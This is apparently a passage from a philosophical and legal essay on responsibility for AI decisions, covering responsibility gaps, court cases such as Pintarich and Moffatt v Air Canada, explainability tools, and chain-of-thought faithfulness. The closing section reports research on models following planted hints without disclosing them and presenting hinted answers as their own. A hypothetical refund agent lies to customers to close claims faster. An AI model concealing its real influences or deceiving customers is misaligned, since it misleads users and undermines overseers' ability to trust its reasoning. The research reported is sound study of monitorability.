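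To separate the two explanations, imagine that everyone leaves a company and its software carries on trading for no one's benefit. If it then polluted a river, a court could still seize its assets to pay for the clean-up, but it would be odd to resent the company or hope that it was ashamed. The company would still be legally liable, but whatever made it a fitting target of blame seems to have left with the people. This supports the objection, at least about accountability.

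### Goals that someone else installed

Developers and the shop gave the refund agent its goals, so one might think its rulings are not really its own. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, since in both cases outsiders impose the values. They add that the systems cannot critically examine and revise those values.

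The American philosopher Derk Pereboom discusses similar cases in people. He imagines a man called Plum who deliberates and then commits a murder for selfish reasons. In one version, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning while he deliberates. In another, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In a third, his community trained him to be selfish, and in the last he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists control him. He finds no difference between one version and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that determinism would rule out responsibility for everyone.

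People disagree about whether the manipulation argument works, but it can work only if Plum weighs reasons and acts on the result. If he didn't, that alone would excuse him, and nothing would follow about ordinary people. So manipulation arguments assume that a manipulated person can still choose. Suppose someone secretly gives Ida an overwhelming desire to save money, and the next day she compares two jars of coffee and buys the cheaper one. She chose the coffee, but it is less clear whether we should blame her for refusing to lend her brother his train fare.

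Himma gives a different example, in which someone injects a man with a drug that makes him uncontrollably angry. Himma says the man has not freely chosen what he does, which seems right, because the drug overrides his evaluation of his options. Ida's new desire changes the standard by which she evaluates her options, but she still acts on her evaluation. Training a model is more like what happened to Ida, or to the Plum whose community trained him. An equivalent of the drug would be software that blocked every refund regardless of what the agent decided.

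Unlike Ida, who had values of her own before someone interfered with them, the agent had no earlier values for training to replace. This makes training look less like manipulation and more like an upbringing. Human beings don't choose their first desires either. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, suggests that a person gradually becomes the source of their own choices, as memories of how earlier choices turned out influence later choices, which produce further memories. Søvik argues that a robot without conscious experience could be responsible to some degree if it developed in a similar way.

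A refund agent with fixed parameters and no record of earlier claims doesn't develop in this way. It might begin to if the shop let it keep notes on its rulings and revise how it handled new claims. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) proposes a related test: attributing ethics of its own to an AI system may be justified once rules that others have imposed no longer best explain its behaviour. On this test, where a value came from matters less than what the system now does with it.

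### The refund agent's ruling

Suppose the agent refuses a refund for a kettle that cracked on its third use, a case its instructions don't cover. The agent is causally responsible for the refusal, just as the loan-scoring model is one of the causes of a rejected application.

Whether the refusal is attributable to the agent depends on how it came about. A refusal that came only from the random draw doesn't express the agent's evaluation. If the agent compared the remedies and rated refusal highest, the refusal expresses how it evaluates such claims. If it refused only customers who wrote in Portuguese, that pattern would reveal something worse, and would still be attributable to the agent. This holds even if the agent didn't invent its standards, just as a clerk's prejudice can be attributable to her even if she learned it from others.

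Answerability is harder to establish. The agent will write a justification if the customer asks for one, but this counts as answering only if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the refusal, and if it can recognise a good objection and change its ruling. The shop could test the second condition by sending the agent sound and unsound objections and checking whether only the sound ones change its ruling. Continuity is also a problem, because if the customer comes back a week later, the agent may have only a written record of the claim, and would then be like a clerk explaining a colleague's ruling.

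The agent does not seem to be accountable on any of the main views. According to Himma and the Strawsonians, blaming it makes no sense if it feels nothing. On Semler's account, a system without experience could in principle be accountable, but it would need moral concepts and moral understanding, not only a policy about kettles. She says that simple chatbots are not moral agents and that artificial moral agents are a long way off. Evidence that the agent compares remedies would not show that it understands why cheating a customer is wrong.

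## Who answers for the system's outputs

If it makes no sense to blame the refund agent for refusing to pay for the cracked kettle, the customer will look to the people at the company that trained the model and at the shop that connected it to a payment system and let it decide claims. Some philosophers argue that these people may not be responsible either, which would leave the customer with a grievance but nobody to blame for it.

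### The argument from lack of control

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias. His paper *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the way people assign responsibility for ordinary products, which is to hold whoever had control responsible. If someone lights a candle in the normal way and burns down their house, they are responsible, because they knew how candles behave and could have put this one somewhere safer. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects users to control an exploding candle.

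Machines that learn upset this arrangement, because neither the manufacturer nor the user can foresee what they will do. Matthias's argument runs:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning machine have that much control.
3. So neither the makers nor the users are responsible for what it does.
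4. The machine is not responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face a gap that its traditional ideas of responsibility could not bridge. Nearly two decades later, he told The Irish Times (2023) that the gap was "widening into a responsibility abyss". His original argument concerned machines that keep learning in use. The refund agent's parameters are fixed, but the argument still seems to apply because nobody can foresee how the agent will rule on every message a customer might send.

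The argument works only if "enough control" means the same in both premises. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), which applies the argument to AI agents that break the law, points out that users, developers and deployers all lack *complete* control of an agent's behaviour. But drivers also lack complete control of a car on an icy road, and they are still responsible for crashes they could have avoided by slowing down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents Matthias as claiming that the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible for it. This is more plausible, but it implies that the shop is less responsible, not that nobody is.

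### The argument from the machine's choice

In "Killer Robots" (2007), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined an aircraft that flies itself, selects its own targets, and deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have tried to surrender. He argued as follows:

1. It is permissible to use a weapon in war only if we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because an autonomous weapon can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
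3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders do not settle which targets the weapon attacks.
4. The weapon is not responsible, because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such a weapon.

Matthias's second premise depends only on the machine being unpredictable. It would be equally true of a device that chose nothing and paid or refused refunds according to the decay of a lump of uranium. Sparrow's second and third premises depend on the weapon choosing. A commander who orders long-range shelling cannot predict where every shell will land, yet is responsible for taking the risk. The commander of an autonomous weapon is supposed to be relieved of responsibility because the weapon selects the target for reasons of its own. Sparrow compares the weapon's programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after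 growing up and leaving home.

Someone else's choice does not always relieve people of responsibility. An adult who gives a toddler a box of matches is responsible for the fire, although the toddler chose to strike one. Parents stop being responsible for their grown-up children because the children have become responsible for themselves, but according to Sparrow's fourth premise, the weapon never becomes responsible for itself. Sparrow anticipates this objection with the example of child soldiers. Their commanders do not control each killing, because the children act on their own judgement, yet the children are not fully responsible for what they do. The example seems to weaken his argument, because most people would blame a commander who sent children into battle more than one who sent adults.

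Evidence that the refund agent chooses would not by itself reduce the shop's responsibility. That would require the agent to be responsible in its own right, which is much harder to establish.

### Starting what one cannot predict

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) replies to Sparrow that the commander could have left the weapon switched off, and so had control and is open to blame. The paper also argues that AI systems are not agents, but the reply does not depend on this, because people can be responsible for what an agent does, as the dog's owner is in Martela's example.

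Blame depends on what someone could have foreseen, not only on whether they could have left something switched off. Someone who starts a car with a hidden brake fault could have stayed at home, but we do not blame them for the crash if they had no reason to suspect the fault. Errors can be foreseeable even when nobody can predict which cases they will affect. Suppose the shop's tests show that its agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid claims. If the shop receives 500 valid claims, it should expect about ten wrong refusals, and if the errors are independent, the chance of none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. If it switches the agent on and gives customers no way to appeal, it can't excuse the refusal of the kettle claim by saying that nobody could have predicted it.

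Blame is harder to assign when the *kind* of error is surprising. Suppose the agent refuses most claims written in Portuguese. The shop is to blame if a few dozen translated test claims would have exposed this. If the shop ran every test that a careful business would run and still missed the fault, blaming it seems unfair.

The same could happen with a human clerk who had shown no sign of prejudice when the shop hired her, but then we could blame her. The agent differs because it has replaced someone who could have been responsible. This would be true even if the agent didn't choose anything, because it would still do the clerk's job and nobody could fairly blame it.

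### Several gaps, or none

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the literature between *fatalists*, such as Matthias, who think the responsibility gap cannot be closed, and *deflationists*, who think existing institutions can cope. The philosopher Daniel Tigard goes further in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), arguing that holding someone responsible is a flexible process that takes several forms and can include machines. When the refund agent makes a bad decision, the shop can demand an explanation, correct the agent or withdraw it.

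People also correct thermostats, though, and nobody calls that holding them responsible. Tigard's approach works best for an agent that is answerable for its rulings, because the shop could then change those rulings by giving the agent reasons instead of reprogramming it. Even so, correcting the agent doesn't help the customer who has already lost her money unless the shop also pays her.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think there are several gaps with different causes. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish:

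- A culpability gap, when nobody is a fair target of blame. The shop would have one if it had tested the agent carefully and still missed the problem with Portuguese.
- A moral accountability gap, when the people involved cannot understand or explain what happened. A shop assistant might have to tell the customer that the system refused her claim and that she doesn't know why.
- A public accountability gap, when citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. This would arise if a benefits office used the agent.
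- An active responsibility gap, when people are not aware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry it out. The developers might assume that the shop will test the agent while the shop assumes that they have done so.

They point out that such gaps can occur with systems that don't learn. The bank's loan officers may be unable to explain a score even if someone wrote the formula by hand. Three of the four gaps depend on what people know and do, so people can close them without making the agent more predictable or settling whether it chooses.

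Some philosophers respond to the culpability gap by proposing forms of responsibility that don't involve blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes *role responsibility*, which comes with a position. If a shop sells a faulty kettle, it is the shop's job to put things right, whoever made the mistake. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions another form that Goetze proposes, vicarious responsibility. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, a good parent apologises and pays for it, even if the parent did nothing wrong. Goetze thinks developers are entangled with their systems in a similar way.

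Under these proposals, the customer gets her refund and an apology, but she has nobody to punish. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*, where people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody deserves punishment. They may then punish someone who doesn't deserve it, such as the shop assistant who passed on the refusal.

### Whom people blame

Experiments show that people blame machines. In a study by Peter Kahn and colleagues (2012), a humanoid robot called Robovie ran a scavenger hunt for 40 undergraduates, with a prize of $20 for finding enough items. The robot miscounted and told them that they had not won. In interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it more accountable than they would a vending machine, but less than they would a person.

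*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* reports two experiments, each with 200 participants, about bail decisions. Some participants read about a human decision-maker or adviser, and others about an AI program with the same task. They then rated the person or program on eight kinds of responsibility. Participants blamed the program about as much as the person and considered it equally a cause of the outcome, but they gave the person more responsibility for what happens now and in the future. They expected both to justify their decisions.

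How much of a mind people see in a system also affects how much they blame the humans involved. In 2021, Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave participants a description of an AI system that risked poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system was, the more blame participants shifted from its human user to the system. In three studies published in 2024, Minjoo Joo found that people who saw an AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more and the company less. The effect on blame for programmers was not significant.

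Most of these participants were judging short stories, and their ratings of blame for a fictional program had no real consequences. The results also describe whom people blame, which may not be whom they ought to blame. Still, a shop that gives its agent a name and a face, and has it write "I have carefully considered your claim", might receive fewer complaints about its own conduct, although it would be just as responsible as before. This supports Hill's worry that saying "the AI decided" hides the people who made the decision.

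### A letter without a decision

Courts have had to rule on whether an automated output was anybody's decision. The best-known Australian case is the Federal Court's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

In November 2014, Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office A$1,156,787.72, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. Ian Celantano, the officer handling the request, discussed it with Pintarich by phone. Pintarich remembered him saying that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with", and asked for this in writing to show his bank. But according to Celantano's note of the call, Pintarich would pay the tax of A$821,762.75 while the office considered the interest.

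Celantano typed some details into a computer template, which generated a letter. He did not read it before it went out on 8 December. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and called this a "payout figure" that included interest. That covered the tax and only about A$17,350 of the interest. Pintarich borrowed the money and paid on time. In February, the office told him that it was still considering the interest. In May, it refused to waive most of it, and by August it wanted a further A$361,222.47. In 2016, it agreed to waive some of this, partly because the letter had misled Pintarich.

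Pintarich argued that the letter was a decision to waive the interest, so the office had used its power and could not later make a less generous decision. Both sides accepted that the office would be bound if the letter was a decision.

Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision to waive interest. They agreed with Pintarich about its natural meaning, but held that such a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had not reached a conclusion. He wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than A$75,000, so he had left the question for later, and nobody else had considered it. The two judges conceded that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

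Justice Kerr disagreed. He pointed out that a court's order is a decision even if it does not express what the judge intended. Similarly, if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it unread, he could not have disowned it later because a typist's mistake had changed its meaning. Kerr would have asked whether the act fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. He added that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", because departments already relied on automated systems for large numbers of decisions. He doubted that cases like this would be rare.

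The judges disagreed about whether a person's failure to reach a conclusion prevented the letter from being a decision. They did not rule that machines cannot decide, and nobody argued that the template had decided anything. It inserted details into standard wording, which is less like choosing than what a thermostat does. The majority's test affects machines only indirectly. If a decision requires an official's mental process, a program that weighed every reason for waiving the interest would still not have made a decision, unless a statute provided otherwise or a court accepted that the program had a mental process of its own.

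Kerr's test protects people who rely on official letters, but it means an agency can make a decision that nobody has considered. This is worrying when the law gives an official discretion so that somebody will consider each case. Kerr would answer that such a decision may be invalid, and that the person it affects can ask a court to set it aside. This seems better than letting the agency disown the letter.

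In October 2018, the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, called this a missed opportunity.

### Programs that form states of mind

When an Australian law authorises automated decisions, it usually names a person, by position, who has ultimate responsibility, and treats the system's decision as that person's own. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) explains this method to officials who are preparing new laws. Social security law has allowed an official to arrange for computer programs to make decisions since 2001. The Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024) counted 46 instances of legislation that authorise automated decisions, with very different safeguards.

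A 2026 reform of the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, takes this method further. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) describes a new section 59B, which lets the head of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computer programs to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or take action that involves "a state of mind being formed". The law then treats the program's actions as the agency head's own. The majority in *Pintarich* looked for a mental process and found none, but this Act lets a program's output count as though the agency head had gone through one. The agency processes over 660,000 claims a day, far more than its staff could check by hand.

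Section 59D of the Act limits this power. The agency head must publish rules that specify the circumstances in which the program always gives a particular answer, and the circumstances must be objective enough for a program to detect. For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the agency head is "satisfied" that the claimant submitted it correctly and on time, and a program can check the date. If the rules give "yes" in circumstances A to D and "no" in circumstances E to H, the program sends every other case to a human official.

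In Drescher's terms, the Act authorises only situation-action machines. A program may exercise a discretion only if the agency head has already decided how. If a public body ran the refund agent under these rules, the agent could refuse a claim that arrived on day 45 of a 30-day period, but it would have to pass the claim for the kettle that cracked on its third use to a person. Critics still regard the power as too broad. Clare Brennan, Sarah Sacher and Edward Santow of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney told a parliamentary inquiry that, to their knowledge, no Australian law had explicitly authorised automated discretion before. In *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026), they recommended that the law generally forbid it unless it clearly benefits the person affected.

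Concern about automated decisions in Australia partly reflects the "robodebt" scandal, in which an unlawful automated scheme wrongly assessed at least 450,000 Australians as owing the government money. In 2023, a Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. Australia still has none, and on 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to create one. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

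### When a company blames its software

In 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after his grandmother died. He asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the correct policy, which was that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 for flights there and back, and the airline refused his claim.

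In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. He also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

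Moffatt and Pintarich both paid money because of an automated message. Moffatt won because he only had to show that the airline had carelessly misled him. Pintarich had to show that the tax office's letter was an exercise of a legal power. His lawyers also tried to argue that the tax office had made a contract with him, or could not go back on what it had told him, but the court ruled that they had raised these arguments too late. His case might have gone differently if he had argued from the start that he had relied on the letter, rather than that it was a decision.

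California has since restricted arguments like Air Canada's. Section 1714.46 of its Civil Code took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, these defendants may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They may still present other defences, such as evidence about causation or foreseeability, or evidence that other people or organisations were partly at fault.

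These two provisions separate Sparrow's argument from Matthias's. A developer can no longer argue that the machine's choice broke the causal link between the developer's conduct and the harm, even if the machine did choose. But it can still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the machine did. If the refund agent harmed a Californian customer by approving a repair to a dangerous kettle, the shop could argue that no careful business would have expected that ruling, but not that the ruling was the agent's rather than its own. A defendant who took proper care may still win, so the section doesn't close the culpability gap.

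### Denying that AI can be a person

If the law made the refund agent a legal person, a customer could sue the agent itself. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that autonomous agents could fill the economy with activity for which no entity is responsible, and that when an agent causes harm, looking for a human or corporate owner may be futile. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can confer for practical purposes, so a legislature could let courts penalise an AI agent without first deciding whether it is conscious. Companies are already legal persons on this basis.

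Several American states have moved in the opposite direction. A 2022 Idaho law rules out personhood for AI, animals and features of the environment. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. Ohio's House Bill 469 would go further. As introduced in 2025, it declares AI systems "nonsentient", bars them from owning property, running companies or marrying, and makes owners and users responsible for harm the systems cause, with developers liable in some cases. The bill lapses if the legislature does not pass it by the end of 2026.

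These laws prevent a company from setting up its software as a separate legal person with no money and leaving injured customers to sue it. That is a good reason for the laws, but it doesn't depend on whether the software is sentient. Ohio could make the shop pay for its agent's mistakes without declaring anything about what the agent feels. If some AI systems later turned out to have experiences, a declaration that AI is not sentient would be false, but the reasons for making the shop pay would still hold.

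### Liability without fault

Customers who cannot show that anyone was careless are the most exposed to a culpability gap. For goods such as exploding candles, product liability law has long addressed this problem by making manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects, even if they took every care. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, extends this liability to software, including AI. Member states were given until 9 December 2026 to bring their laws into line, and the new rules cover products that reach the market after that date.

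The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link when it is likely. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This reverses Matthias's inference, since the manufacturer answers for the product's unpredictability too. But Matthias was writing mainly about whether such liability would be just, so the directive doesn't refute him. A manufacturer can escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence.

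The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss, so it would not help a customer who didn't get her refund. If the agent had told her the cracked kettle was safe to keep using, and the kettle had scalded her, she might have a claim against the agent's manufacturer as well as the kettle's.

### Decisions with no human in them

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. When the basis is a contract or consent, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording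 the article as a list of the cases in which such decisions are allowed.

In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what counts as a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman who was then refused a loan. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it in deciding whether to lend.

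Under the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a loan-scoring model only recommends if a loan officer has the final say. Under the EU Court of Justice's *SCHUFA* ruling, however, producing the score may already be the decision if the officer nearly always follows it. The court read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have let lenders and agencies avoid the rule by dividing the work between them. It did not claim that the formula had weighed anything. In the Australian case *Pintarich*, the majority read the word narrowly, and the taxpayer lost a benefit that a letter from the tax office had promised him. Courts seem to interpret "decision" according to what each law is for, so their use of the word is little evidence about minds in either case.

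Article 22 might not protect the customer with the kettle, because a small refund may not be significant enough. From 10 December 2026, according to Mondaq, organisations under Australia's privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when computer programs make, or substantially shape, decisions that significantly affect people.

### Which rules depend on whether machines choose

The customer who bought the faulty kettle has a simpler remedy than any of these. In many countries, the seller must repair it, replace it or refund her. Her claim depends on the sale and the fault, so the agent's ruling cannot remove it. The table lists what each of the other rules depends on.

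| Rule | What settles the case | Where it could matter whether the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Majority in *Pintarich* | Whether an official reached a conclusion | If someone argued that a program has a mental process of its own |
| Kerr's test | The agency's normal practices and how the act would appear to others | Nowhere |
| Australia's 2026 disability scheme reform | Whether the law treats the output as the agency head's | In the limits, which reserve open judgements for people |
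| *Moffatt* | Whether the company carelessly misled a customer | Nowhere, unless the chatbot became a legal person |
| California's section 1714.46 | The defendant's own conduct, causation and foreseeability | Nowhere: the barred defence fails even if it is true |
| EU product liability | Defect, damage and a causal link | Nowhere |
| Article 22 | Whether a human had a real part in a significant decision | Nowhere |

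Criminal law is the main exception to this pattern, because many crimes require a guilty state of mind. Suppose the refund agent learned that it closes claims faster if it falsely tells customers that the law gives them no right to a refund. A clerk who did this deliberately might be guilty of fraud. The agent cannot be guilty, because it isn't a legal person, and the shop's staff may not have known. A court could order the shop to compensate the customers, but it might have nobody to convict. Proof that the agent chose to deceive them would not change that, but evidence of when a manager first learned of the lies might.

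## Explaining and overseeing the outputs

A manager who learns that the refund agent has been lying to customers will want to know why. When a person does something, "why?" can have three kinds of answer. If a clerk refuses to refund a broken kettle, one answer describes what caused the refusal, such as events in her brain at the end of a ten-hour shift. Another gives the reason she acted on, perhaps that the customer seemed to have dropped the kettle. A third gives a reason that would justify refusing, such as a guarantee that excludes accidental damage.

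If the clerk refused because she disliked the customer's accent, and the customer really had dropped the kettle, there was a good justification for refusing, but she didn't act on it. Philosophers call the consideration someone acts on a *motivating reason*, and a consideration that counts in favour of the act a *normative reason*. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) gives the example of John, who donates blood only because the transfusion service will test it for a disease he fears he has. His reason explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting patients at risk.

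Every output of a machine has a cause, and many outputs can also be justified. For example, a guarantee that excludes dropped kettles can justify refusing a claim for one, whatever caused the machine to refuse it. But a machine acts for a reason of its own only if it chooses, meaning that it settles on an output because of how it evaluates the options.

### Explaining a refused loan

Suppose the loan-scoring model estimates an applicant's chance of default as (*d*/*i*)², where *d* is the applicant's debt and *i* is their yearly income, and the bank lends when the estimate is below 4%. (Real models use many more details and can't be written out so briefly.) Steve earns £30,000 and owes £9,000, so his estimate is 9% and the bank turns him down.

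This formula is short enough that the bank could show it to Steve. For more complicated models, companies use programs that produce an explanation afterwards. LIME, one of the best known, fits a straight-line formula that roughly matches the model for applicants like Steve, and shows how much weight the formula gives to each detail. Close to Steve's figures, each £1,000 of debt adds about 2 percentage points to the estimate. He might conclude that paying off £2,500 would bring him down to 4%, but each further repayment lowers the estimate by less than the one before, so he would only get down to 4.7% and the bank would refuse him again. For Stacey, who earns £60,000 and owes £15,000, £1,000 of debt adds only about 0.8 points. Babic and colleagues make the general point that a straight line that matches a curve at one place won't match it everywhere.

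Another program, SHAP, uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint bill fairly. It compares Steve with a reference applicant, say someone who earns £40,000, owes £4,000 and has an estimate of 1%, and divides the 8-point difference in their estimates between income and debt. Changing the debt to Steve's raises the estimate by 4.1 points if we change it first and by 7.2 if we change it after the income, so debt gets the average, 5.6 points, and income gets the other 2.4. A different reference applicant would give different shares.

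Babic and colleagues argue that such programs are offered as a source of motivating reasons but cannot supply them. That is true, and the loan-scoring model has no motivating reason for them to find. The formula turns Steve's details into a number, and the bank refuses him for its own reason, which is that it loses money on applicants who score above 4%. The bank can answer his question completely by giving him the arithmetic, its reason for the cut-off, and whatever it thinks makes the cut-off fair. LIME offers a rough version of the arithmetic, which may still help him if nobody describes it as the model's reason.

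### Is a justification enough?

Babic and colleagues go further and argue that people need a right to a justification, not an explanation. They compare the overseer of an AI system to an appeal judge, who asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's written opinion are sound. The appeal judge does not ask about the trial judge's actual motives, which might include a former prosecutor's bias towards the police. People also don't need to understand something to trust it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works, and patients trust it because of the trials and the institutions that approved it.

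Understanding how a program works can even reduce trust in it. Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, transparent program that ranks patients for donated organs by sensible criteria, but also marks down anyone who drives a red sports car. Nobody would want to depend on it, because everyone could see how it worked.

This is persuasive about the loan-scoring model, because the bank has to justify its policy and there are no hidden motives in the formula. It is less persuasive about a system that acts on considerations of its own. Suppose the refund agent refuses a claim written in Portuguese on day 45 and cites the shop's 30-day limit. The refusal is justified. But if the agent was really responding to the language, it will also refuse the next Portuguese claim, even if that one arrives on day 10. What a chooser acted on in one case is evidence of what it will do in others. An appeal judge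 can ignore the trial judge's motives partly because she is reviewing one decision, and Babic and colleagues accept that even she would want to know about a bribe.

The table shows which answers are available for four different rulings.

| Ruling | What produced it | Consideration acted on | What might justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan-scoring model's score leads to Steve's refusal | The formula and the cut-off | None of the model's own; the bank acted on the cost of bad loans | A fair policy on risky lending |
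| The refund agent refuses a late claim because its instructions say to | The instruction and the date | At most that the claim was late; the reason for the limit is the shop's | A time limit the customer accepted |
| The refund agent compares the remedies for a cracked kettle and refuses | The comparison inside the model | Whatever counted against paying in that comparison | Evidence that the customer misused the kettle |
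| The refund agent scores a refund highest but draws a refusal at random | The random draw | None | The same evidence, though only by luck |

The third row is the only one in which the agent has a reason of its own for the manager to discover. List's argument that an intentional explanation presupposes options applies there too, since the considerations against paying explain the refusal only if paying was an option for the agent. In practice, the manager would probably look for the reason in the text that the agent writes before it rules. Whether that text contains the reason is an empirical question, and psychologists were asking it about people long before language models existed.

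### People's accounts of their own reasons

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the right-hand pair to the left-hand pair by almost four to one, yet none mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their own judgements from general ideas about what would make someone judge that way, rather than observing them, which is why an onlooker's guess is often about as good.

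The stockings are an imperfect test because the shoppers were picking. They had no reason to favour the right-hand pair, so asking for one invited them to invent it. *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, provides better evidence because the options differed. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. After some of these choices, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

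Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% counting those who mentioned suspicions later. In the other trials, they explained a choice they had not made. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*.

The man can't have chosen his photograph for the reason he gave, because he described something that only the other photograph showed. So people can give a fluent, sincere explanation that is wrong. The experiment doesn't show how often they do this when nobody has tampered with the photographs, and choosing between two strangers' faces matters much less to most people than choosing a job. Still, a shop that compares its refund agent with a human clerk shouldn't assume that the clerk's account of her reasons is accurate.

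### Written reasoning

Many language models produce reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. In a 2025 paper, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google distinguished two roles it can play. Sometimes the answer is in effect already fixed, and the reasoning is a justification added afterwards. At other times, the model can't reach the answer without working it out in text, so the reasoning has to contain at least some of what produced the answer.

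Researchers can separate the two by planting a hint. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested eleven models on difficult science questions, using 60 for each model that it could usually get right. In one condition, a few lines of data next to the question contained a wrong answer. They measured

Δ = (rate of following the hint without mentioning it) − (rate of giving that same wrong answer with no hint)

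Subtracting the second rate removes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Δ ranged from 0.03 for gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron3-120b to 0.38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. So on at least 38% of questions that it could usually answer, GPT-5.5 gave the planted wrong answer without mentioning in its reasoning where the answer came from.

In another condition, the data contained a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer, and Δ fell to nearly zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but it almost always acknowledged them. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B, with a Δ of 0.17, though it saw a different kind of puzzle from the others. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether the models failed to solve the puzzles without writing out the steps, or became less willing to use the result once they had to write them out.

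Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but was average at concealing it, whereas GPT-5.5 followed them only moderately often and concealed it more than any other model. A manager therefore can't assume that the models that take the most hints also hide the most. The models also tended to mention hints that they could have decoded silently. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, and warn that training that rewards concealment might remove it.

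They also compared four stages in the training of OLMo-3, an open model. After the stage in which it learned from examples of good answers, the model often worked out the correct answer, noted that this conflicted with the hint, and wrote that it would follow the hint anyway. After the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of better and worse answers, it followed hints less often. But when it followed one, it tended to rework its derivation until it reached the hinted answer, and to present the result as its own. This looks much like the case of the man with the earrings, except that the researchers know what the real influence was.

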